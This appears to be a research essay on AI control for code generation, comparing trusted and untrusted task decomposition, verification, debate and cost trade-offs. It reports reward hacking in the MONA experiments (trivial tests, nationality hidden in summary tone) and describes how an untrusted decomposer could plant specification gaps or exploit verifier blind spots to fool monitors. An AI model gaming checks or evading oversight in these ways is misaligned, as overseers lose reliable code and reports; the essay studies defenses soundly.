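Boundary flaws differ in what is wrong with the specifications, and so in which check finds them:

| Fault | An honest mistake | A check that finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No part has a necessary duty | The request says to hold back disputed invoices, and no specification mentions disputes | Go through the request and name the part responsible for each demand |
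| Two specifications conflict | The reader delivers amounts in cents, and the part that writes the payment file assumes euros | Compare what each part delivers with what later parts assume |
| A requirement or test is weaker than the user's | The second part must return "no cancelled invoices", which an empty list satisfies | Look for a wrong output that would meet the specification |
| The script assembles the parts wrongly | The script passes the adder the list from before the second part ran | Run the whole program on a file that contains a cancelled invoice |

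The repeated invoice is a case of a missing duty, because no part has to remove repeats. Comparing neighbouring specifications reveals the problem only because the decomposer wrote down the adder's assumption that no record is repeated. If the specification had told the adder to sum whatever records it received, every comparison between neighbours would pass, and 240 would be the correct sum under that specification. Only the final check against the request would fail. A decomposer that states its assumptions makes its own mistakes easier to find, but the specifications as a whole still need to be compared with what the user wanted.

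Software can do some of the checking. A type checker confirms that each part receives the kind of data it takes. It would reject a script that passed a single number to a part that takes a list. It wouldn't detect an amount passed in cents instead of euros, because both are numbers. Nor would it detect an unfiltered list passed instead of the filtered one, because both are lists of records.

Formal verification goes further. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer gives each piece of code a contract made up of *preconditions*, which must hold before the code runs, and *postconditions*, which must hold when it finishes. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the example of a method that adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop. Dafny proves the postcondition that the result equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2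 for every *n*, whereas a test would cover only a few values. When one method calls another, Dafny uses only the second method's contract to verify the first, so a proof about the whole program also shows that the contracts fit together.

A proof shows only that the code meets its contract, though, and the contract may be too weak. If the contract says only that the output has no cancelled invoices, a method that always returns an empty list meets it. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a way to catch such contracts, in which the programmer writes a test case and asks the verifier to prove the expected answer from the contract, without running the code. For the second part of the payment program, the test could be a list of two invoices, one of them cancelled, and the expected answer would be a list with only the other one.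 The proof fails with the weak contract, because that contract also allows an empty list.

The same idea works for a whole split. Before anyone writes code, a reviewer could check whether the four specifications guarantee a payment of 120 for the file with the repeated invoice, and would find that they don't. Tests are still worthwhile after a successful proof, since the contract may not match what the user meant. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) runs ordinary tests on programs that have already passed Dafny's verifier.

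### Tests that are correct but too easy

A set of tests can miss part of the user's request even if every test in it is correct. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn to write such tests when its reward depends on passing them.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, was trained to solve short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for each problem. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a solution and was rewarded mainly for the share of its own tests that the solution passed.

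With ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives the first step credit for rewards earned in the second, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. In some cases all the tests had the same right answer. For example, if a problem asked whether a number is prime, ten tests on prime numbers would all be correct, but a function that always answered "yes" would pass them. The model's measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, held-out tests.

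Farquhar and colleagues then changed only how the training assigned credit. In their method, the test-writing step earned only the score for its tests, and nothing for what happened afterwards. That score was as incomplete as before. The model's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the held-out tests. They trained ten models with each method, so the difference probably isn't due to one lucky run.

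Gemini already solved these problems well, so the researchers artificially weakened it to give training something to improve. Their prompt called it a "bad programmer" who should write an "incorrect solution". They believe this affected what the model tried during training. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach this shortcut, but not how often that would happen with an ordinary prompt.

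One model wrote both the tests and the code, which matches neither the trusted split nor the untrusted split. The closest comparison is a decomposer that gets a reward whenever the implementer meets its specifications. That decomposer would have a reason to write easy specifications, whatever its intentions before training. Keeping the implementer fixed during training may not remove the problem. In another experiment in the same study, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a second, fixed model decided on the loans. When the first model's reward depended on those decisions, it learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summaries.

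A developer who trains a decomposer should therefore be careful about rewarding it for the implementer's success. Rewarding specifications that a reviewer approves before any code exists would be safer, though the decomposer could still learn to write specifications that merely look good to the reviewer.

### How often people make interface mistakes

The classic studies of software faults counted a broader class of errors than boundary flaws. *Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1982) examined 215 errors in a program of about 90,000 lines for planning satellite missions. The largest class, at 39%, was interface errors, which involved anything a module (a named unit of the program) used from outside itself, such as shared data or another routine. This class included wrong calls to correctly specified routines, which are the implementer's mistakes and not boundary flaws.

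Programmers could correct 89% of the errors by changing one module, if repeated slips with the same cause count as one error. Basili and Perricone took this as a sign that the modules didn't depend on each other much. The figure doesn't show that the specifications fitted together, since changing only the reader would also fix the repeated invoice. Basili and Perricone attributed 48% of errors to requirements or specifications that were wrong or that someone had misread. Many of these errors were in modules reused from earlier projects, whose specifications weren't clear enough for the new purpose. A decomposer that builds on existing code could easily make the same mistake.

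Shorter modules also had more errors for their length. Modules of up to 50 executable lines had 16.0 errors per thousand lines, compared with 6.4 in modules of more than 200 lines. Basili and Perricone think the most likely reason is that interface errors are spread evenly across modules of all sizes. They also suggest that programmers may have taken more care with long modules, or that long modules still contained undetected errors. If their main explanation is right, cutting a program into shorter parts for a weak reviewer creates more places for boundary flaws. A chain of four parts has three boundaries, and a chain of ten has nine. If any part can affect any other, the number of pairs rises from 6 to 45.

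Larger systems had higher shares of interface faults. *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) reports that interface faults made up 68% of the faults in a large real-time system studied in Perry and Evangelist's earlier *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*. Perry and Stieg also surveyed programmers who had fixed faults in an AT&T system of at least a million lines. Perry and Stieg classed 49% of the design and coding faults as interface faults, and these took 56% of the effort spent fixing all design and coding faults.

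The programmers also gave an underlying cause for each fault. About 80% of the faults they blamed on incomplete or missing requirements were interface faults, as were about half of those they blamed on an incomplete or missing design. Given how often each cause occurred, these two groups of interface faults together made up roughly 17% of all design and coding faults. This may be the closest the old studies come to a rate for boundary flaws.

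The figure is rough because the programmers answered anonymously and from memory, up to nine months after the repair, and Perry and Stieg couldn't check the answers. It is also a share of the faults found, so it doesn't measure how many programs had such a fault. The programmers could also ask a colleague what another part did, which isolated implementers can't do.

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 came from a part that didn't meet its specification, although it resembles a textbook boundary flaw. Software on the ground reported the effect of small thruster firings in pound-seconds, and the navigation software read the numbers as newton-seconds, so it underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45. The requirements specified metric units, as NASA (2009) points out, but the contractor's software didn't follow them. The specifications were compatible, and testing the contractor's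 software properly against its own specification would have revealed the error.

A test of the whole system might also have revealed it. The investigation board listed the lack of complete end-to-end verification of the navigation software among eight contributing causes, according to SpaceWar. Developers rarely know in advance whether the code or the specifications will be wrong, and a test of the whole program can detect errors in either.

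### Whether models can write specifications that fit

The most direct evidence about models comes from DafnyCOMP, a benchmark introduced in *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). It tests whether models can write contracts for several functions that depend on each other. It has 400 programs of two to five functions. In 300 of them, the functions form a chain, where each one's output is the next one's input. The other 100 have more complicated connections but no loops.

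More than 58% of the models' answers passed Dafny's verifier on earlier benchmarks with single functions. On the chains, the best model solved at most 2% of the programs even with eight attempts at each, and most models solved fewer than 1%.

As Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper, they took programs that Dafny had already verified and removed the contracts from every function. The model had to write new contracts, and the program counted as solved if Dafny could verify it again. A common failure was a postcondition slightly too weak to establish the precondition of the next function. One such gap could make the proof fail further down the chain, even though each contract looked reasonable by itself. The missing promise in the payment program, that no invoice appears twice, is the same kind of gap.

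Some of the drop would occur even if fitting contracts together were no harder than writing them separately. If a model gets each contract right 58% of the time and its errors are independent, it would complete about 20% of three-function programs and 7% of five-function programs. The 2% result on chains is well below both figures, but the functions were also harder than those in the earlier benchmarks. Xu and colleagues chose ones with complicated control flow, and the programs needed about 3.5 times as many verifier annotations as those in one earlier benchmark. The drop from 58% to 2% therefore overstates the effect of combining functions.

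The models are also old. The 2025 version tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models may do much better, so the low scores are more relevant to a trusted split, where the decomposer is assumed to be weak.

Feedback from the verifier seems to help a lot. To build the benchmark, Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 translate 1,200 Python programs into verified Dafny. The model worked on small fragments, combined them step by step, and could revise each program up to ten times after the verifier rejected it. It succeeded with 564 programs (47%). This was a different task, because the model wrote the code as well as the contracts and could adjust one to suit the other. Still, the result suggests that a weak decomposer should get a chance to correct its specifications before an implementer sees them.

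A high score on other verification benchmarks wouldn't show that a model can split a task. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests the implementer's job. In each of its 12,504 tasks, a model receives a formal specification and has to write code that provably meets it. For one of its sources, the benchmark even splits larger files so that each task has a single method and its dependencies. DafnyCOMP is closer to the decomposer's job, but a decomposer has to write its specifications before the code exists, and usually in English.

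Writing specifications in English is easier in some ways, because no verifier rejects them for small technical omissions. But when two Dafny contracts don't fit together, a failed proof alerts the developer. Without that check, a program built from two mismatched English paragraphs may run for months before someone enters an invoice twice and exposes the problem. Formal contracts aren't a complete answer either, since proving large programs still takes expert work. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), which deals with large programs, combines help from models with human supervision.

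### Accidental and deliberate boundary flaws

A weak trusted decomposer will probably leave some gaps in its specifications by accident, judging by DafnyCOMP and by how often human engineers do. When a specification doesn't cover a case, an honest implementer usually does something sensible, such as stopping with an error, but an untrusted one may exploit the gap.

Isolating the copies from each other limits their ability to exploit gaps between the parts. The copy that writes the adding-up part is told it can assume no invoice appears twice, but it can't see whether any other part ensures this, so it can't tell whether the gap is real. In a good split most assumptions hold, so code that misbehaves only when one fails would usually never misbehave.

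The decomposer can also remove much of this freedom by requiring each part to check its assumptions and stop if one fails. The specification then covers every input, and the monitor can reject code that does anything else. This is practical only for assumptions a part can check. To check its own, the adder would need invoice numbers, so it would see a little more of the company's data.

An untrusted decomposer can deliberately leave real gaps in the specifications. But it relies on the trusted implementer to unknowingly write something harmful, and it can't fully control how the implementer fills a gap. If the implementer stops whenever an assumption fails, some deliberate gaps become harmless, but this doesn't help when the specifications never mention something the program must do.

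Suppose a weak trusted model leaves a harmful gap in 10% of the tasks it splits, and whole-program tests catch four out of five of those gaps. Then 2% of tasks would ship with a gap that the implementer could exploit. A stronger untrusted model acting honestly might leave gaps in only 3% of tasks, so 0.6% would ship with one. On these invented numbers, the untrusted split looks safer, but only if the strong model is honest. A hostile model could leave gaps in the tasks that the tests cover worst, and 0.6% would then not be a reliable estimate of how many tasks ship with one.

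The rate of accidental flaws helps a developer judge a trusted split because it limits how many gaps an implementer can find. To judge an untrusted split, the developer needs to know how well the monitor can compare a whole set of specifications with the request when a stronger model has chosen those specifications.

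## Whether a weaker party can check a stronger model's split

In an untrusted split, a weak monitor has to decide whether a stronger model's specifications would produce the program the user asked for. *Factor(U,T)* reports that monitors judged an untrusted decomposer's instructions poorly when they saw only those instructions. A monitor also can't rely on a split looking clear, since people who compared two divisions of a program did about as well as chance at picking the more helpful one. Researchers have tried to help the weaker party by having a second strong model oppose the first, and by having software check a proof.

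### How a split can hide an error from everyone

The first approach grew out of debate, a proposed training method in which two AI models argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One model supports its answer with several smaller claims, the other attacks the claim it thinks is wrong, and they repeat this until they reach something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work for code review. A dispute about a large change to a program might narrow to which version of a library the company runs, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

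Debate only works if the second model can find the wrong claim. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that the second debater often couldn't, based on experiments with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could break a question into claims that couldn't all be true, without either debater knowing which one was false. Barnes and Christiano called this an *obfuscated argument*.

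Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A debater arguing that it has no prime factors can pick a suitable number *X* and claim that there are none below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which one without factoring the number.

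Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because an honest debater could probably convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more concerned that they seemed able to build a similar argument for every physics question they had been studying. In such an argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It then supports that claim in the same way, and after many repetitions it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

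A judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. An obfuscated argument is hard to tell from an honest one because almost all its steps are correct too. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few flaws.

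An untrusted decomposer could defend its split with an argument like this. It might list forty kinds of invoice and claim that the program would pay the right amount for each. A monitor might have good reason to think the design is unsound but be unable to say which claim is false.

### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a method in which one model, the *prover*, divides the problem into subclaims. A second model, the *estimator*, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, so it doesn't need to find the flaw.

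1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, such as "Would this split pay every supplier correctly?" The estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
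4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, which implies an answer to the question. The prover gains if this answer differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if the difference goes the other way. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2 with that subclaim as the question.
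6. After a fixed number of splits, a human judge settles the last claim, and the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

The rewards grow from round to round, so that catching the estimator late makes up for earlier losses.

Suppose the answer is yes only if all ten subclaims are true. The estimator starts with 0.9 for the whole question, then gives each subclaim 0.9 and treats them as independent, which implies a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, that all ten are true. A prover that said the first estimate was too high gains 0.55 on average, before any weighting for the round. To avoid this loss, the estimator would have to start at 0.35 or give each subclaim about 0.99.

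The probability that all ten subclaims are true depends on how their errors are related, and the same applies to the parts of a program. If there is always exactly one false subclaim among the ten, that probability is 0, even if each one is likely to be true on its own. The estimator therefore has to estimate how the subclaims are related as well as how likely each one is.

An obfuscated argument can have ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, with neither model able to tell which. The estimator can give the whole question a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.9. These estimates are consistent if exactly one subclaim is false, so the prover gains nothing from the first comparison. The prover then has to pick a subclaim and say whether 0.9 is too high or too low. If it says "too low" and the judge settles that subclaim next, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time.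 Its average gain from hiding the flaw is therefore zero, even though the estimator never finds it.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantees depend on how sensitive the prover's argument is to small errors. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every *ε*, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* probability of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong. A smaller *ρ* means the argument is less sensitive to errors in its subclaims.

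Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. An error rate of ¼ per favourable study can therefore make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4. For a claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, *ρ* is 10, because an error rate of 1/10 per subclaim is enough if each subclaim is wrong in a different tenth of cases.

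An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim, as above, and proves two results.

*Completeness* means that an honest prover can win. If the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim and its argument is *ρ*-stable, it earns on average at least

1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹

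where *d* is the number of times it splits a claim before the judge decides. This holds for nearly all questions, no matter how much computing power the estimator has.

*Soundness* means that a dishonest prover can't do as well. For every prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

*P*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*

where *P* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and *η* is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover that is right 60% of the time earns at most about 60% of the honest reward. Training that increases the reward should therefore favour correct answers. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a prover can't get around it by choosing a fragile argument.

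### Why it rejects some correct arguments

Suppose a developer sets *ρ* to 4, and an honest prover makes a true claim that depends on ten true subclaims. A dishonest estimator gives the claim a probability of 0. It then gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and reports that exactly one is wrong, which is consistent with its first answer. The prover can now expose an error of only 0.1. If the prover splits the chosen subclaim into ten more, the estimator can spread the error again, down to 0.01 per claim. The error shrinks tenfold with each split, but the rewards grow only fourfold. After two splits, the honest prover earns 1/100 on average, compared with at least 1/64 for a stable argument. Each further split makes the shortfall worse.

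The numbers in this exchange are the same as in the obfuscated argument, with 0 for the conclusion and 0.9 for each subclaim. In that argument the estimator was honest and the prover's claim was false, whereas here the estimator is dishonest and the claim is true. The method can't distinguish these cases, so it rejects both. This makes the method less useful, but it avoids rewarding a prover for a false claim.

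The developer could set *ρ* to 10 and accept such arguments, but training would be slower because a useful training signal takes roughly *ρ*ᵈ debates. Three splits would take 64 debates if *ρ* is 4 and 1,000 if *ρ* is 10. Ordinary debate with ten subclaims per split would also need about 1,000 if the second model picked subclaims at random, so the new method has little advantage for an argument in which every subclaim matters.

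Arguments about programs often depend on every step being right. For example, a chain of four parts passes only if all five checks on how its specifications fit together succeed, so one missing guarantee can ruin the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods might use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

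### From a training theory to a coding system

A developer who runs an untrusted split needs a decision about one particular set of specifications, but the theorem is about average rewards over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they don't prove that the judge can always tell who is right. A decomposer that is correct on average could still leave a harmful gap in the payment program the developer is building.

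The estimator in the theorem is also not a weaker party, because in the proof it computes its probabilities by repeatedly querying the prover's strategy and so can draw on whatever the prover knows. A trusted monitor usually can't do that. Suppose an untrusted decomposer plants a gap that makes one of ten subclaims false, and a weak estimator gives each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true. The decomposer can pick the false one, say that 0.9 is too high, and receive a reward of 0.9 when the judge agrees. That is far more than an honest prover would have earned, so the rewards no longer favour honesty.

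The proof also doesn't give a practical way to build the estimator. It shows that a good estimator exists by improving one step by step, but every step uses the true answers, which nobody has. Its bound on the size of the estimator includes a factor of 8 to the power of *q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Real training might find a good estimator with much less computation, but the paper reports no experiments. It recommends some, and advises updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. It also leaves open how to handle systematic errors in human judgement and information that a prover hides in its subclaims.

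A developer can still borrow the idea that the decomposer has to justify its split, so the monitor doesn't have to find the fault. In the code review example, the prover has to supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if no single test is convincing. If the code is too tangled for anyone to find the bug, the estimator can give low probabilities. A monitor of specifications could likewise reject any split it can't follow. A weak monitor might then reject most of the ambitious plans, which are the reason to use a strong decomposer.

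### Letting software check the contracts

If the specifications are formal contracts, a stronger model can propose them and a program can check whether they fit together, so nobody has to trust the model.

*CONVER* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for C programs. The tool starts from an assertion, a statement in the main program that must be true when the program runs. A language model proposes a contract for each function. A conventional checker called ESBMC replaces every function with its contract and checks whether the assertion follows. Then it checks whether each function's code meets its contract. If both checks succeed, the assertion holds for the whole program, within the checker's limits.

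The model also uses the checker's results to correct its contracts. It has to strengthen them if the assertion doesn't follow from them, and weaken any contract that its function fails to meet. The tool allows up to five such corrections, then up to five more with a different method that draws on all the earlier failures.

Pirzada and colleagues tried it with three models. The table shows how many programs the tool verified with each:

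| Programs | Qwen3.5-Plus | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-OSS 120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 simple exercises | 40 | 37 | 43 |
| 17 short programs based on models of reactive systems | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 6 routines from a certificate parser | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 11 programs with difficult loops or recursion | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 24 programs of about 2,000 to 4,300 lines | 11 | 12 | 15 |

The success rate was between 82% and 96% on the simple exercises, most of which were under 100 lines. Nearly all successes needed only one round of checking. ESBMC verified 10 of the 24 longest programs without any contracts, so the contracts added between one and five verified programs.

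These results look much better than those on DafnyCOMP, where the best model wrote working sets of contracts for at most 2% of chained functions. The tasks differ a lot, but one likely reason is that ConVer's contracts only have to be strong enough to prove one given assertion. The model also gets specific feedback each time it fails.

The first of the two checks uses the contracts and the main program but not the code inside the functions, so in principle a developer could run it on an untrusted decomposer's contracts before the trusted model writes any code. The check would expose any missing guarantee that let the assertion fail, however convincing the decomposer's explanation was. But Pirzada and colleagues started from finished programs, so their model never had to choose which functions a program should have.

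An untrusted decomposer could exploit gaps in the checker. A contract can list the data that a function may change, but ESBMC doesn't support such limits for data that the function reaches through a pointer (a stored memory address). ConVer therefore deletes those limits from the contracts before checking. A function could then change a supplier's account number through a pointer without violating any limit the tool checked. Pirzada and colleagues disclose this gap. They ran each configuration only once, and most of their programs had a single assertion, whereas a payment system would need many.

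### Proofs of larger systems

Proofs are also feasible for much larger systems, at least when people have written the specifications. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 tasks from eight systems written in Rust, including an operating system and a memory allocator. For each task, a model had to prove that one piece of the system met its specification, and a verifier called Verus checked the proof.

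Success rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 94% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 when both worked as general-purpose coding agents. With an agent built specifically for Verus, o4-mini reached 41%. Opus 4.5 completed 93% of the tasks from one system that was not public when the models were trained, so memorised proofs don't explain the result.

In 460 of the tasks, the human experts had divided the proof into smaller results, called lemmas. Yang and colleagues removed the lemmas and made the models divide the proof themselves. Opus 4.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 71% to 57%. On the hardest system, Opus 4.5 proved only 41% of the tasks without lemmas, at an average cost of $96 each. A model that divides a proof badly wastes money, but it can't make Verus accept a false result, so even an untrusted model can safely divide a proof.

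That protection requires the developer to control what the verifier checks. Verus has annotations that make it accept a claim without proof, and an untrusted model could add one or weaken the statement it was supposed to prove. Yang and colleagues ran a separate program to check that the models hadn't changed the task. A developer would need to do the same, which a weak party can easily do.

Like the vericoding benchmark, this one tests how well models do the implementer's job. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models are good at turning a project's goal into the right specification for each function. The models they tested are from 2025 and early 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

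### Whether the top specification says what the user meant

Software can check that contracts imply an assertion, but not whether the assertion is what the user wanted. For the payment program, the assertion might be that each supplier receives the sum of the amounts on its uncancelled rows. The checker would certify a program that pays a repeated invoice twice, because that program satisfies the assertion. If the assertion requires each invoice to count only once, the check fails until some part of the program removes the repeats.

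The decomposer should therefore not write the assertion that the checker uses to judge its split. If it does, it can leave out a requirement, and every later proof will still succeed.

Models sometimes weaken requirements even when nobody wants them to. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave three models 303 C functions and asked for everything that VeriFast, another verifier, needs to prove them correct. Each function came in three versions. One described its behaviour in plain language, and the other two used formal contracts, one more complete than the other. This produced 2,727 results.

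VeriFast verified 31.4% of them. The share rose from 24.6% with plain language to 39.9% with the most complete contracts. The models also changed what the code did in 9% of the results, although some of these changes were errors that kept the code from compiling.

Fan and colleagues then compared the contracts in the models' answers with the intended behaviour. When the models started from plain language, 114 of 909 contracts were too weak and another 43 differed in some other way, about 17% in total. When they started from formal contracts, under 3% differed. A weaker promise is usually easier to prove, so verification can succeed even when a contract has been weakened.

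The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are old by now, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But none of the tested models was trying to weaken a contract. An untrusted decomposer that turned a plain request into an assertion could choose which requirement to drop and make the omission look like an ordinary mistake.

It is safer for the trusted side to write the assertion or to check it word by word against the request. For the payment program, this might mean reading a few lines instead of having the monitor compare four specifications with one another and with the request. Large systems need much longer specifications. The tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench came with an average of 498 lines of specification, and those from the hardest system with about 2,000. Not all of those lines express what a user wants, but someone has to identify the ones that do.

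The reviewer also needs to know what the user meant. A person in accounts can say whether the company should pay only once for an invoice that appears on two rows, but probably can't read a formal assertion. Someone has to translate between what the user meant and the assertion, which is hard even for people who know the notation. When Fan and colleagues independently judged whether the models' contracts matched the plain-language descriptions, they disagreed with each other more than 275 times, mostly because the descriptions were ambiguous.

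## Weighing safety gained against work lost

A monitor that misses some of a stronger model's flaws can still be worth using if the extra finished work is valuable enough. To decide, a developer has to measure the value of finished tasks and the harm of missed flaws on the same scale.

### The value of a task

Let *U* be usefulness, *M* the missed-flaw rate, *B* the benefit of a correctly finished task, and *L* the loss from a missed flaw. If a task that doesn't ship is worth nothing, the average value per task is

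*V* = *U* × *B* − *M* × *L*

Write *t* for the trusted split and *u* for the untrusted split. If the trusted split has the lower missed-flaw rate, it is the better choice when

*L*/*B* > (*U*ᵤ − *U*ₜ) / (*M*ᵤ − *M*ₜ)

Suppose the trusted split finishes 60% of tasks and misses flaws in 1%, while the untrusted split finishes 68% and misses flaws in 4%. These numbers are invented, like all the rates for the arrangements below. Over 100 tasks, the untrusted split finishes eight more and misses three more flaws. The trusted split is therefore better if a missed flaw costs more than 8/3 (about 2.7) times what a finished task is worth. If a finished task is worth €500, the threshold is about €1,333.

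*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) does the same calculation with real data on consultants who used GPT-4 for a task it handled badly. Those who also got an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without the model, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The tool therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. A reader can apply this threshold without knowing exactly how long a correction takes.

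Medical researchers have a way to find the ratio at which someone trades one harm against another. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A developer could ask the accounts department how many finished programs it would give up to avoid one wrong payment run. If the answers range from 5 to 20, the trusted split beats the untrusted split over the whole range, so nobody needs to settle on one number.

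### Which input matters most

Changing one rate at a time moves the break-even ratio as follows:

| Change to the example | Break-even ratio |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.7 |
| Untrusted split finishes 64%, not 68% | 1.3 |
| Untrusted split finishes 72% | 4.0 |
| Untrusted split misses flaws in 2%, not 4% | 8.0 |
| Untrusted split misses flaws in 8% | 1.1 |
| Trusted split misses flaws in 0.5%, not 1% | 2.3 |
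| Trusted split misses flaws in 2% | 4.0 |

Reducing missed flaws by one percentage point changes the break-even ratio more than increasing usefulness by one point. If the untrusted split missed flaws in 3% of tasks instead of 4%, the ratio would rise from 2.7 to 4.0, while one more point of usefulness would raise it only to 3.0. If the untrusted split missed no more flaws than the trusted one, there would be no break-even ratio, and the untrusted split would be better however much harm a flaw did. That could happen if the stronger model is honest and leaves fewer accidental gaps.

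The harm from a missed flaw can matter more than any of these rates because it varies so much from program to program. If one missed flaw outweighs the value of 100 finished tasks, the trusted split is better whenever it lowers the rate of missed flaws by at least 0.4 percentage points, even if the untrusted split finishes every task. Using a stronger model wouldn't tell us how much harm a flaw does. That depends on the deployment, as *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) says of the harm from errors in defending models against planted instructions.

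Measuring differences this small takes many tasks. With 200 separate tasks for each split, the margin of error would be about 9 points on the 8-point difference in usefulness and about 3 points on the 3-point difference in missed flaws. With 2,000 tasks each, the margins would be about 3 points and 1 point. Vickers and colleagues argue that one should choose the option with the highest expected value even if the difference isn't statistically significant, just as a commuter would take a bus that averages 30 minutes over one that averages 35. That is reasonable for usefulness, but a larger sample won't correct a missed-flaw rate measured while the untrusted model was behaving well.

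### The two baselines

Vickers and colleagues always compare a medical test with treating everyone and treating no one. The alternatives to splitting a programming task are to have the trusted model do all of it, or to have the untrusted model do all of it under review. The table gives invented rates for both alternatives, and the value per task when the harm from a missed flaw is 1, 10 or 50 times the value of a finished task. The unit is the value of one finished task.

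| Arrangement | Usefulness | Missed-flaw rate | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted model does everything, under review | 75% | 6% | 0.69 | 0.15 | −2.25 |
| Untrusted split | 68% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.28 | −1.32 |
| Trusted split | 60% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Trusted model does everything | 45% | 0.5% | 0.445 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With these rates, a developer should let the untrusted model do the whole task if the ratio is below 3, use the trusted split between 3 and 30, and have the trusted model work alone between 30 and 90. Above 90, even the trusted model's work has negative value, and the developer should leave the job to its engineers or not do it.

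With these numbers, the untrusted split is never the best choice, although it beats the trusted split when one missed flaw counts for less than 2.7 finished tasks. Compared with the trusted split, it gains 8 finished tasks for 3 extra flaws, or about 2.7 tasks per flaw. Letting the untrusted model do everything gains 15 for 5, or 3 tasks per flaw. A developer who would accept the risk of the untrusted split would therefore do better to let the untrusted model do everything. If the untrusted model working under review had a missed-flaw rate of 8%, the untrusted split would be best when a missed flaw counts for between about 1.8 and 2.7 finished tasks.

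Suppose both splits also ship accidental flaws in another 5% of tasks. The break-even ratio between them stays at 2.7, because the added flaws lower the value of both splits equally. But at a ratio of 10, the value of the trusted split falls from 0.50 to zero, so a developer who compared only the two splits would choose one that isn't worth running.

Accidental flaws can be far more common than 5%. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier coding agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, with instructions that never mentioned security. Each agent passed the functional tests on at least 73.6% of the tasks, but none passed both the functional and the security tests on more than 25.1%, so every agent wrote working but insecure code for at least 48% of the tasks. The tasks all came from places where programmers had already made a security mistake,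 so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. But a trusted model working alone will still write some flawed code.

### The cost of the extra steps

Splitting a task takes model time and review time. If *K* is the value of that time per task, the net value becomes *U* × *B* − *M* × *L* − *K*. If the trusted split takes extra time worth 5% of a finished task's value compared with either baseline, it is the best choice when the ratio is 4–20, instead of 3–30. If the extra time for either split is worth more than about 12%, neither split is ever the best choice. The developer should then let the untrusted model do everything if the ratio is below about 5.5, and the trusted model do everything if it is above.

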